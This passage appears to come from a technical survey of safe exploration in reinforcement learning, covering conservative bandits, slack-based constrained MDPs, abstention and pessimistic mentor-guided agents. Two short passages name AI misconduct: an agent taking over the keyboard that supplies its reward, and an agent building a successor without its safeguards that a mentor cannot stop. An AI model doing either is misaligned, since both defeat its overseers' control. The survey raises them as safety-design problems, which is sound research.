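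A fixed impact penalty or limit can reduce reward at every step forever, whereas a floor on total reward affects the average less and less over time. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) explains the difference: conservative exploration constrains the learning algorithm, while a constrained MDP constrains the optimal policy. A limit on impact may permanently exclude the bold policy, but a floor on total reward never excludes the best arm, because that arm earns at least as much as the default.

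However, the floor applies only to the running total. After 9,000 default steps, the agent in the example is 450 above the floor, so it may earn nothing for the next 1,000 steps. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) prevents this by requiring the expected reward of every episode to stay close to the fallback's. Wu and colleagues' constraint also concerns expected rewards, so bad luck can still push actual revenue below the floor. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to the rewards the agent actually receives.

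### Many similar actions

In an ordinary bandit, the regret added by caution grows with the number of actions, which is a problem for an agent that chooses among thousands of advertisements. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, describe each action by d numbers and assume that its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown but the same for all actions, so the agent learns something about every action from each trial. It plays the most promising action only if the constraint would hold under the worst weights that fit its data.

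They proved that such an agent plays the default only a limited number of times, however long it runs. Suppose the default always pays r and falls short of the best action by Δ. Apart from logarithmic factors, the price of caution is then proportional to

Δ/(αr(αr + Δ)).

With r = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, tightening α from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the added regret about 14 times as large. If the agent also has to learn the default's reward, the denominator becomes (αr)², but the added regret still does not grow with T.

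In simulations with 100 actions, the default action was the tenth best. The cautious agent never broke the constraint in the first 1,000 steps, while an ordinary optimistic agent broke it in a large share of those steps when α was small. The cautious agent also lost less reward at the start, because the optimistic agent tried some very poor actions. After 40,000 steps, the cautious agent's average regret was approaching that of the optimistic agent.

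In both bandit models, an action affects only the reward of the step in which the agent takes it. The default therefore remains available and will yield as much reward as before, whatever the agent tries.

### When a fallback stops working

In an MDP, an exploratory action can take the agent to a state where the fallback performs badly. Suppose an agent has built up a budget of 45 over 900 default steps, with the same μ₀ and α as before. It then tries an action that earns nothing and leads to a state where the default earns only 0.2 per step. The floor keeps rising by 0.45 per step, because it depends on what the default would have earned if the agent had followed it from the beginning. Each default step therefore lowers the budget by 0.25, and the budget runs out within 180 steps. If the agent cannot leave this state, it cannot restore the budget, however cautiously it acts from then on.

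*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) solves this problem by assuming that the MDP is ergodic, so that every policy keeps returning to every state. Its algorithm extends UCRL2, the optimistic algorithm for communicating MDPs. Before running a new policy, the agent makes a pessimistic estimate of the total reward from its past policies and the new one, with a deduction for reward lost while moving between states. If this estimate is below the floor, the agent follows the fallback instead.

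The algorithm's regret grows as √T, like UCRL2's, but the number of fallback steps can also grow as √T instead of staying nearly constant. The bound contains a "worst-case diameter", the average time the slowest policy takes to get from one state to another. UCRL2's bound uses the fastest policy, which may take far less time. The bounds differ because a pessimistic estimate has to allow for how long a bad policy might keep the agent in poor states.

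Ergodicity is a strong assumption for a safety method because it excludes traps and even the simplest fallback, standing still forever. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether an agent without resets needs this assumption. With resets, the problem is almost the same as in a bandit, and they prove that the number of fallback episodes grows only logarithmically.

They tested the algorithm on a stock-keeping problem in which the fallback earned 0.565 per step and the optimal policy 0.603. The agent satisfied the constraint at every α they tried, while UCRL2 often broke it during the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps. The cautious agent followed the fallback at first and took longer to approach UCRL2's behaviour when α was smaller.

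### Slack below a limit

A fallback can also keep an agent within a limit on a separate cost, such as impact. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the agent knows a strictly safe policy, whose cost c₀ is below the limit b. The slack, b − c₀, determines how much the agent can explore.

Suppose the agent wants to try a policy whose cost might be as high as w. It can toss a weighted coin before each episode, try the new policy with probability q and otherwise follow the fallback. Its expected cost is then at most (1 − q)c₀ + qw, which stays within the limit if

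q ≤ (b − c₀)/(w − c₀).

With an impact limit of 0.3 per step and an untried policy whose impact might be 1, the slack has the following effect.

| Impact of the fallback | Slack | Largest share of episodes for the untried policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 22% |
| 0.29 | 0.01 | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0% |

Without slack, the agent can never try the policy. With very little slack, it collects information so slowly that it has to follow the fallback for a long time.

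Liu and colleagues' algorithm, OptPess-LP, chooses among whole policies instead of tossing a coin. It follows the fallback until a pessimistic estimate of the fallback's cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and the limit b. After that, it runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit. With high probability it never exceeds the limit, and its regret over K episodes against the best policy within the limit is proportional to √K/(b − c₀), plus a term that hardly grows with K.

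That second term can still be very large, because the agent may initially stay on the fallback for about H⁴S³A/(b − c₀)² episodes if the slack is below 1. For a small problem with 10 states, 2 actions, 5 steps per episode and a slack of 0.5, this is five million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is an upper bound, and the real period may be much shorter.

Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, extended the approach to rewards that change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. Their algorithm tosses the coin described above. They proved that its regret is of order √K/d² for a slack d below 1. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, improved this to √K/d with a closer look at the same algorithm:

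1. Let e be the amount by which the untried policy might exceed the limit, according to a pessimistic estimate. The coin's probability q then satisfies (1 − q)d ≤ qe.
2. The expected number of fallback episodes, which is the sum of 1 − q, is therefore at most 1/d times the sum of qe.
3. The agent learns about the untried policy only when it runs it, which happens with probability q. Each such episode reduces the uncertainty behind e, so the sum of qe grows only as √K.

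They then considered the case where the known fallback has little slack but another policy has much more. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, uses the fallback to search safely for a policy with at least half of the largest possible slack ρ, then adopts that policy as its new fallback. Its regret is of order √K/ρ + 1/(dρ). With d = 0.01, ρ = 0.3 and a million episodes, this formula gives about 3,700, compared with 100,000 for √K/d. These figures leave out constants and the size of the MDP. Zuo and Stradi also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm that always stays within the limit can improve on this dependence on K, d and ρ by more than logarithmic factors.

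Little slack in the original fallback therefore adds an amount of regret that does not grow with K. But if every policy has little slack, √K/ρ is large, and the lack of slack multiplies the regret. One likely reason is that the best policy often reaches the cost limit, so even with slight uncertainty about costs, the agent keeps returning to its fallback.

### What the slack results take for granted

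All these results assume resets, which ensure that the fallback always begins where people have tested it. The slack of a fallback describes a whole episode from the usual starting state, not what happens if the agent switches to the fallback after an exploratory action has gone wrong. For example, braking is a safe fallback for a car on an empty road, but not for one that has stopped on a railway crossing.

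The agent also has to observe the cost of each step, though the readings can be noisy. It could not learn to avoid a harm that nobody notices, such as a leak of private records. And the cost of an episode needs an upper bound, since otherwise w could be infinite and q would have to be zero.

As with the adjustable penalties, the limit applies only to the expected impact. In the second row of the table, the agent is allowed to run a policy with an impact of 1, more than three times the limit, in 22% of its episodes. This is acceptable if the impact is wear on a machine, but not if an impact of 1 means a death.

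If the agent knows no safe policy, it cannot guarantee that it will stay within the limit, even in its first episode. Liu and colleagues' second algorithm needs to know only that a policy with cost c₀ exists. It keeps total violation below a constant, but in this total, later episodes below the limit can offset earlier violations. An algorithm in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confines all violations to an initial phase in which the agent looks for a safe policy. If no policy stays strictly below the limit, *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) shows that regret of order √K is still possible, but total violation also grows as √K.

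### Abstaining when losses have no limit

Budgets and slack fail when a single step can do unlimited damage. In the website example, the agent would need about 20,000 default steps to offset an exploratory step that might lose 1,000, and no number of them could offset an unlimited loss. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study this case for an agent with no mentor to ask.

At each step the agent receives an input x, a point described by n numbers, and either abstains or commits. If it abstains, it earns 0 and learns nothing about what committing would have earned. If it commits, it follows a policy it learned earlier and can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. The distance ‖x‖ from the origin measures how unfamiliar an input is, and the policy works well at the origin. The reward for committing is Lipschitz, meaning that it differs between two inputs by at most L times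 the distance between them. Regret measures how much less the agent earns than it would by making the better choice for each input.

Their first theorem shows that the agent needs caution. Suppose the inputs are independent draws from a distribution so spread out that the average of ‖x‖ is infinite. Then for some reward function, any agent that always commits on the first step has infinite expected regret. To prove it, let committing earn 1 − L‖x‖. This function satisfies all the assumptions. Abstaining on the first step would have earned 0, so the expected regret of that step alone is at least

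E[0 − (1 − L‖x‖)] = L·E‖x‖ − 1 = ∞.

No later success can make up for this, because regret at every other step is at least zero. The result matters because standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every action once.

The second theorem shows that caution is sometimes not enough. Suppose every input lies at distance T from the origin, where T is also the number of steps. Then no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. Consider two environments:

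- In the good one, committing always earns 1.
- In the bad one, it earns 1 − L‖x‖, which is 1 − LT for every input the agent sees.

Until the agent first commits, its observations are the same in both environments, so it has the same probability p of ever committing. Its expected regret is at least p(LT − 1) in the bad environment. In the good one it is at least (1 − p)T, because an agent that never commits loses 1 at every step. These bounds add up to at least the smaller of LT − 1 and T, so one of them is at least half of that. With L = 1 and a million steps, the agent's expected regret is at least about half a million in one of the two environments. This is the same argument as in Heaven-or-Hell, with a huge one-off loss instead of a trap.

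Liaw and Plaut's algorithm therefore learns only within a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin, and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes of side T^(−1/(n+2)) and keeps committing in each cube until the data show, with high confidence, that committing there is harmful. Inside the region it is thus as optimistic as an ordinary algorithm, and it is cautious only in where it sets the boundary. The radius is fixed during a run but grows with the planned number of steps, from about 14 for a million to 28 for a trillion. The loss from a mistake inside the region is at most about L·ln T, which is small compared with T.

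If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, expected regret is at most of the order of

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T).

The first term is the regret from learning inside the region, and the second is the reward that the agent may give up by abstaining outside it. Both are sublinear in T, but their averages per step can shrink very slowly. Ignoring logarithms, halving the average loss from the first term takes 8 times as many steps when n = 1 and 4,096 times as many when n = 10. In a run of 500,000 steps, the trusted region contains about 2,100 cubes when n = 1 but more than 10¹⁶ when n = 10, so the agent could visit almost none of them when n = 10. An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most T, and even for n = 1, the first term without its constants exceeds T until T reaches about 24 million.

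The second term depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur. For a standard Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values fairly often, about 4.8% of inputs fall outside the region in a run of 500,000 steps. If committing would have been safe everywhere, abstaining on these inputs loses about 24,000. Halving the 4.8% share requires squaring the number of steps, to 250 billion.

Liaw and Plaut ran simulations with n = 1 and up to 500,000 steps. They compared their algorithm with always committing, always abstaining and Lipschitz UCB1, a standard optimistic algorithm. The inputs came from either a normal or a Cauchy distribution.

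| Reward for committing | Inputs | Always commit | Always abstain | Lipschitz UCB1 | Cautious algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere | normal | optimal | linear regret | good | good |
| 1 everywhere | Cauchy | optimal | linear regret | good | good |
| 1 − distance from origin | normal | very poor | linear regret | good | good |
| 1 − distance from origin | Cauchy | very poor | linear regret | very poor | good |

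Only the cautious algorithm performed well in all four settings. Lipschitz UCB1 failed only when extreme inputs were both common and dangerous, which suggests that this kind of caution is unnecessary if either condition is missing. The tests were simple, with only one dimension and a reward that fell steadily with distance. They included no other cautious algorithm because Liaw and Plaut found none that allowed a fair comparison.

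The model requires the agent to know L and the amount of noise in advance. If the agent's value for L is too low, the algorithm underestimates how much rewards can vary within a cube and how large a loss inside the trusted region can be. Liaw and Plaut also acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in every sense, since a loss of a million ruins a run of a million steps but is negligible over a trillion. The loss from a trap, by contrast, keeps growing for as long as the agent runs, and their theorem does not cover traps.

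## Can a pessimistic agent still learn to perform well?

Conservative UCB is pessimistic only when checking whether an experiment could push its total reward below the required minimum. A fully pessimistic agent also chooses the action whose worst plausible value is highest. This makes it avoid unfamiliar opportunities as well as unfamiliar dangers, including dangers its designer never thought of. It therefore needs someone else to explore for it, and in the main results on pessimistic agents a mentor does this.

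### How pessimism alone fails

Suppose an agent has data from 100 past trials of each of two arms, whose true average rewards are 0.55 and 0.5. It scores each arm by a lower bound, the observed average minus 1/√n, where n is the number of trials, and pulls the arm with the higher score. In the data, the better arm averaged only 0.48, which happens about one time in ten, while the worse arm averaged 0.5. The lower bounds are 0.38 and 0.40, so the agent pulls the worse arm. With more data, that arm's bound rises towards 0.5, while the better arm's bound stays at 0.38 because the agent never pulls it. Unless the worse arm has an early run of poor results, the agent keeps pulling it forever and loses an average of 0.05 in reward per step, or 50,000 over a million steps.

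An optimistic agent would start with the same mistake but correct it. Its upper bounds would be 0.58 for the better arm and 0.60 for the worse one, so it would also pull the worse arm first. With more pulls, the worse arm's upper bound would fall towards 0.5, and the agent would switch once that bound dropped below 0.58.

Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, proved that this failure can happen at any level of pessimism. They study customers who arrive one after another, read all earlier reviews of two products and choose the product with the higher lower bound. As everyone sees the same data, the customers together act like a single bandit agent. The data start with N₀ reviews of each product. If the true averages differ by less than about 1/√N₀, the probability that nobody ever chooses the better product is at least a constant divided by √N₀. The proof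 combines two independent events:

- The better product's first N₀ reviews average below some threshold.
- The worse product's running average never falls below a slightly higher threshold.

The worse product always has at least as many reviews as the better one, so its deduction for uncertainty is no larger and its lower bound stays higher. The size of the deduction doesn't matter, provided that N₀ is large enough to keep the lower bounds above zero. If the products differ by Δ and the failure has probability p, expected regret is at least pΔT, which is linear in T.

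Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, showed that for any number of arms, a pessimist's worst-case regret over T steps is at least 0.15T/√m, where m is the number of trials of the least-tried arm in the initial data, or 0.07T if m is below 5. With m = 100, the bound is 15,000 over a million steps. More initial data would reduce the loss per step, but running the agent for longer would not.

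Pessimism is better when the agent has only a few steps left. Suppose 9,999 of 10,000 past trials used the same arm. In a run of one step, an optimist will usually pull the other arm and have no chance to use what it learns. Apart from constants and logarithms, its worst-case loss compared with the policy that produced the data is 1, while the pessimist's is at most 0.01. Sentenac and colleagues' algorithm therefore combines the two rules using a budget like that of Conservative UCB, pulling the optimist's arm when the budget allows and the pessimist's arm otherwise. Over a million steps with the same data, their formula bounds the algorithm's worst-case regret at about 30,000, while the pessimist's is at least 70,000.

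If each customer has some fixed probability of being sufficiently optimistic, regret grows only as log T, even if all the others are pessimists, because the optimists try the better product often enough for everyone else to recognise it. In an environment with traps, however, optimistic experiments could be fatal, so a pessimistic agent needs to get new experience from someone who already knows how to act safely.

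### Planning for the worst of the likely models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent of this kind for very general environments, which may contain traps and may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent has a countable list of world-models, one of which is the true environment, and a second list of models of its mentor. It gives each model a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Values are multiplied by 1 − γ, so they lie between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent does the following:

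1. It ranks the world-models by their current weight and keeps the most probable ones until their combined weight exceeds β, a number below 1 that sets how pessimistic the agent is.
2. For every possible policy, it finds the lowest value under any of these models, and it selects the policy for which this lowest value is highest. The result, Y, is the agent's pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their weights, and calculates the value X of acting like that mentor in that world.
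4. It adds a random positive number Z to Y. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero, it queries the mentor, who chooses the action. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

If Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and X exceeds Y by 0.2, the agent has a 10% chance of querying the mentor. It therefore queries more often when the mentor might do much better.

An example with four world-models and two plans shows the effect of β.

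| World-model | Weight | Value of plan A | Value of plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0 |

With β = 0.8, the agent considers only models 1 and 2. The worst values under these models are 0.8 for plan A and 0.6 for plan B, so it chooses A. With β = 0.95, it also considers model 3, under which A is worth only 0.1, so it chooses B. With β = 0.99, it considers all four models and returns to A, because B is worthless under model 4. Raising β makes the agent consider more dangers, but doesn't always push it towards the same plan.

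### Why the agent catches up with its mentor

Cohen and Hutter proved that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy eventually matches or exceeds the value of the mentor's policy, and that the probability of a query goes to zero. Both results hold for any β below 1. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A world-model that keeps making wrong predictions about what the agent experiences loses its weight. All the models the agent still considers therefore come to agree with the truth about the agent's usual behaviour, and the worst of them is then nearly correct.
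2. Suppose the mentor's policy remained better than the agent's by some fixed margin, again and again. The random draws would keep revealing this advantage, so the agent would keep querying.
3. These queries would show the agent what happens when the mentor acts, so the remaining models would come to agree on that too. The agent's pessimistic value for imitating the mentor would approach the true value, and the agent would start imitating the mentor.
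4. Any advantage the mentor still had would therefore have to lie further and further in the future, where discounting makes it negligible. This contradicts the fixed margin.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds but note that traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments. The result on queries doesn't limit their number either, because it shows only that the probability of a query goes to zero. The probability at step t could be 1/√t, which would mean about 2,000 queries in a million steps, or 1/ln t, which would mean about 79,000.

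Like own-history regret, the comparison leaves out any ruin the agent has already suffered. An agent can also match its mentor without planning for the worst, as Mentee does. The reason to use pessimism is therefore the harm it prevents while the agent is learning.

The agent can also surpass its mentor. In one example, choosing heads gives a reward of 1 and choosing tails gives 1/2. The mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, so its policy always has a value of 3/4. The agent has to reach this value at every late step, even when it is about to choose tails. If it alternated between heads and tails, its value just before choosing tails would be below 3/4, because the lower reward would come first. It therefore has to choose heads more than half the time.

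The guaranteed improvement is tiny. With γ = 0.99, the proof ensures heads on only about 50.07% of steps, so it does not rule out a loss of nearly 0.25 per step compared with always choosing heads. Cohen and Hutter expect a much larger improvement in practice. They argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent can exploit any pattern that is 99% likely to be real, and that people often overlook such patterns.

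### How pessimism protects precedent

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, μ the true environment and w(μ) its prior weight. The probability that the agent's own policy never causes E for the first time, however long the agent runs, is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)).

Here c_E compares the prior weight of μ with that of another model, μ_E. This model is identical to μ until E happens, after which the reward is zero forever. The agent's list has to contain μ_E, which it does if checking whether E has happened takes little enough computing time and memory. By definition, c_E · w(μ) is simply the prior weight of μ_E. The proof has four steps:

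1. Until E happens, μ and μ_E predict exactly the same observations. No evidence can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their weights stays at c_E.
2. The true model can lose weight through misleading observations, but rarely much. The chance that its weight ever falls to 1/k of its prior value is at most 1/k.
3. With at least the stated probability, the weight of μ_E therefore stays above 1 − β forever. The models that the agent ignores have a combined weight below 1 − β, so μ_E is never one of them.
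4. Under μ_E, a plan that begins by causing E has a value of zero. If another plan has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers it. If none does, Y is zero and the agent queries the mentor.

Leike and Hutter used a similar model, in which any deviation from a poor policy is followed by zero reward, to show how a bad prior can make AIXI follow that policy forever. Cohen and Hutter use the same effect to protect the agent, and the mentor keeps it from getting stuck.

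The designer does not have to describe E or even be able to recognise it. If the mentor would never cause a certain catastrophe, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause it either. E could also be the event "the agent takes an action the mentor would never take". The probability that the agent ever does this goes to zero as β approaches 1, provided the event is simple enough to check.

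Cohen and Hutter suggest that pessimism could also stop an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose a person types the reward at a keyboard. The agent's data fit both a model in which the reward is whatever number someone types and a model in which the reward is the person's satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by taking over the keyboard to find out which model is true. A pessimistic agent that considers both models has to judge this plan by the second, in which the takeover brings no benefit.

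How pessimistic the agent has to be depends on the prior. If μ_E has a prior weight of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999, and with β = 0.95 the bound guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor choose every action for a period before the agent takes over would raise w(μ), the weight of μ. It would not raise c_E, which stays small if E is complicated.

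The protection also covers good events, so if a discovery's description is simple enough for the theorem to apply, the agent cannot make it before the mentor does. Once E has happened, μ_E predicts zero reward, so the next positive reward refutes it and the theorem no longer keeps the agent from causing E again. The agent also has to compare every policy under every likely model, which is feasible only for very simple lists of models.

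### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* achieves a similar effect with a simpler agent, which maximises ordinary expected value. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. After a long period of good rewards, the agent expects them to continue as long as it behaves as usual. It therefore believes that trying something new could gain it little and might lose it a great deal.

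Suppose the agent's present plan has a value of 0.8. A novel plan has a value of 1.0 if it succeeds, but with probability p it leads to a reward of −L forever. The novel plan's expected value is then (1 − p) − pL = 1 − (L + 1)p. If L = 99, the agent accepts the novel plan only if p is below 0.2%. An agent whose worst imaginable reward was 0 would accept a p of up to 20%.

A second mechanism applies when every option looks dangerous. If the value of the best available policy falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the action for that step. With L = 99, this happens when even the best policy has a 2% chance of ruin and would otherwise have a value of 1.

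| L | Chance of ruin above which the agent refuses the novel plan | Chance of ruin at which a mentor takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2% | 20% |
| 99 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 999 | 0.02% | 0.2% |

The agent doesn't explore by itself, so it also hands control to a mentor at random times. At each step t when no mentor is in control, it starts a rollout with probability t^(−1/3). It picks one of its mentors at random, according to preset weights, and that mentor chooses the next ln t/(6(1 − γ)) actions. The rollouts have to be about as long as the agent's effective horizon because some of the mentor's good results may arrive late. They also lengthen slowly as t increases, so the rewards that fall outside them matter less and less.

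### How quickly the agent matches its best mentor

At each step, the gap between the best mentor and the agent is the value of the mentor's policy minus the value of the agent's, both from the agent's current situation, or zero if the agent does at least as well. The capability theorem bounds the expected sum of the *squared* gaps over T steps by a quantity of order T^(2/3) · log T. The comparison includes only mentors whose chance of selection is above some fixed level.

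This also limits the number of bad steps. Each step with a gap of at least 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to the sum of squares, so the number of such steps is at most 100 times that sum. The share of bad steps therefore goes to zero. The paper describes the result as regret of order T^(2/3+ε), for any ε above zero, and proves that the number of steps with a gap above a given size grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε).

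The plain sum of the gaps, which is the usual form of own-history regret, can be larger than the sum of their squares. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most √(T × the sum of squares), which is of order T^(5/6), ignoring logarithms. If the gap were 0.1 at each of a million steps, the squares would add up to 10,000, or T^(2/3), while the gaps would add up to 100,000, or T^(5/6). Ignoring logarithms again, halving the average squared gap takes 8 times as many steps, but halving the bound on the average gap takes 64 times as many.

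The exponent 2/3 comes from a trade-off over how often to explore. If rollouts begin with probability t^(−a), the time spent on them grows roughly as T^(1−a). But when rollouts are rare, the agent sees less of what its mentors do, which adds a term of order T^(2a). Both terms have order T^(2/3) when a = 1/3.

In practice, the agent depends on its mentors for a very long time. With γ = 0.99, the schedule works out as follows.

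| Step | Chance that a rollout begins | Length of a rollout | Share of steps in scheduled rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1% | 230 | about 70% |
| 10⁹ | 0.1% | 345 | about 26% |
| 10¹² | 0.01% | 461 | about 4% |

An agent that acted once per second would take 32 years to reach step 10⁹, and its mentors would still be choosing a quarter of its actions. This is workable if the mentors are trusted programs but hardly if they are people. The bound becomes informative even later, because it contains the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3), which for L = 99 exceeds T until T is about 2 × 10¹⁴.

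The value trigger adds a limited amount to the mentors' work. The expected number of steps on which the best value falls to −1 or below is at most L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w(μ)), however long the agent runs. With L = 99, γ = 0.99 and a true environment that takes 100 bits to describe, this is about 690,000 steps. The bound relies on discounting. An agent may take extremely long to become confident that no negative reward will ever come, but it becomes confident much sooner that none will come within its effective horizon.

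### What the handcuffs prevent

The safety theorem defines a moment as novel if a short computer program that reads through the agent's history would halt exactly there. For example, a short program can halt when the agent first opens a valve, but only a long one could single out an ordinary moment in the middle of a routine.

The agent's prior covers all computable environments and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. For every halting program, the prior includes an environment that behaves normally until the program halts and then gives a reward of −L forever. If the program is short, this environment has substantial weight, and no observation made before the program halts can count against it. When the resulting probability of ruin reaches 2/(L + 1), the expected value is at most −1, and a mentor takes over.

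It follows that the agent's own policy never causes an event E before a mentor does, provided that

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where K(E) is the number of bits in the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a fixed constant. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's theorem, this one has no probability of failure and does not depend on how complicated the true environment is. It also covers repetitions. If L is well above the required minimum, E has to happen many times through the mentors before the agent's own policy can cause it.

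The required L doubles with every extra bit in the description of E. For an event that takes 20 bits to describe, L has to be about a million times 2^C, and the paper does not give a value for C. The capability bound contains the factor (L + 1)², which roughly quadruples with each extra bit. A designer who wants protection against more complicated catastrophes therefore gets a much weaker guarantee of performance.

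The paper discusses several further limitations:

- No computer can run the agent exactly, because its prior covers all computable environments.
- The agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, so it cannot reach a level of performance that its mentors have never shown if a simple program could recognise that level.
- The mentors have to be safe in situations that other policies have created. One mentor might open a valve that it always closes later, and then lose control to another that doesn't know the valve is open.
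- The agent might build a successor that lacks the handcuffs, and a mentor who took control of the original agent might be unable to stop it.

However, a mentor only has to know a safe action, whereas a supervisor who blocks the agent's mistakes would have to recognise every dangerous one.

### Regret against a guaranteed value

Both of these agents need the true environment to be among their models. An environment that contains people and other computers is usually too complicated for that. Infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory that Kosoy and Appel helped develop, allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the environment. For each action, the hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over outcomes rather than just one. The outcome at each step can follow any distribution in the set, even the worst one for the agent. For example, a household robot might have exact probabilities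 for how objects move but only a range of possibilities for what people will do.

Every hypothesis then has a guaranteed value, which is the highest expected reward per step that an action secures against the worst distribution in its set. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) defines regret over T steps as T times this value, minus the agent's expected total reward in the worst environment that fits the hypothesis.

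This comparison policy can be much weaker than the optimal one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests a bandit in which each arm's chance of a reward can change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2 because its guaranteed minimum is higher. It doesn't switch, however well arm 1 performs, because an adversary could be making arm 1 look attractive. In the worst case, the chance of a reward is always 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. The agent then loses 0.3 per step compared with the best arm, or 300,000 over a million steps, but its regret against the guaranteed value is zero. An agent whose prior favours arm 1 could lose 0.5 per step.

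The agent can do better if it also considers hypotheses that guarantee higher rewards. Appel and Kosoy note that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis in its class must achieve nearly the highest value that any true hypothesis guarantees. If the class includes the true hypothesis "arm 1 has an expected reward of at least 0.7 at every step", the agent's average reward must approach or exceed 0.7. The agent is therefore pessimistic only about what a hypothesis doesn't specify, and it can still learn which hypotheses are true.

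Appel and Kosoy's algorithm learns this with a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that makes money when the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts contradict it. Another bettor makes money when the forecasts of reward are too high. The algorithm sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can win forever, so the forecasts can't stay badly wrong or too optimistic for long. The agent then chooses actions that either earn nearly the guaranteed value or help tell the hypotheses apart.

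How fast regret grows depends on how much reward the agent can lose under hypotheses that its data cannot yet distinguish. Appel and Kosoy measure this with a coefficient that depends on ε, the precision of the data. If it shrinks in proportion to ε, their upper bound on regret is of order √T, apart from the effect of estimation error. If it shrinks only as √ε, the bound is of order T^(3/4). They also prove that if it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve regret of order T^q for any q below 1.

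For robust MDPs, in which the environment can choose each transition from a set, they obtained regret of order

H · √(S³AT)

over T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). With 10 states and 2 actions, and with rewards on the same scale, the new formula gives the smaller number only after about 20 million episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve √T.

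This bound, like many for constrained MDPs, assumes that the agent returns to the start after each episode. Without resets, a hypothesis could still allow for traps, but only by lowering the guaranteed value. If it allowed for the possibility that no action would ever give any reward, the guaranteed value would be zero, and an agent stuck forever without reward would have no regret.

The 2026 experiments also include the trap bandit mentioned earlier. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of giving −1,000. The Bayesian agents assume a probability of either 99% or 1% that the world is risky.

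| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Pessimism therefore helped a lot compared with using a badly wrong prior, and made no difference when the prior was right and most worlds were risky. In mostly safe worlds, it multiplied the median regret by about 100. The figures are consistent with the infra-Bayesian agent choosing the worse arm at almost every step of a 100-step run, losing 0.4 each time.

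*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* acknowledges that its regret bounds remain linear. In the safe worlds, this happens for the same reason as it does for the pessimist with two ordinary arms. The worse arm behaves identically in safe and risky worlds, so the agent cannot learn from pulling it that the better arm is safe, and it has no mentor to learn this from.

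## How much help does a deferring agent need?

A mentor can solve the Heaven-or-Hell problem with one answer because the agent has only one decision to get right. In a larger world, the agent must repeatedly judge whether it knows enough to act without help. It may enter a trap if it asks too rarely, but asking too often saves the mentor little or no work. Cohen and Hutter's theorem on their pessimistic agent does not bound the total number of queries, but other researchers have proved bounds on both queries and regret.

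### A short list of possible worlds

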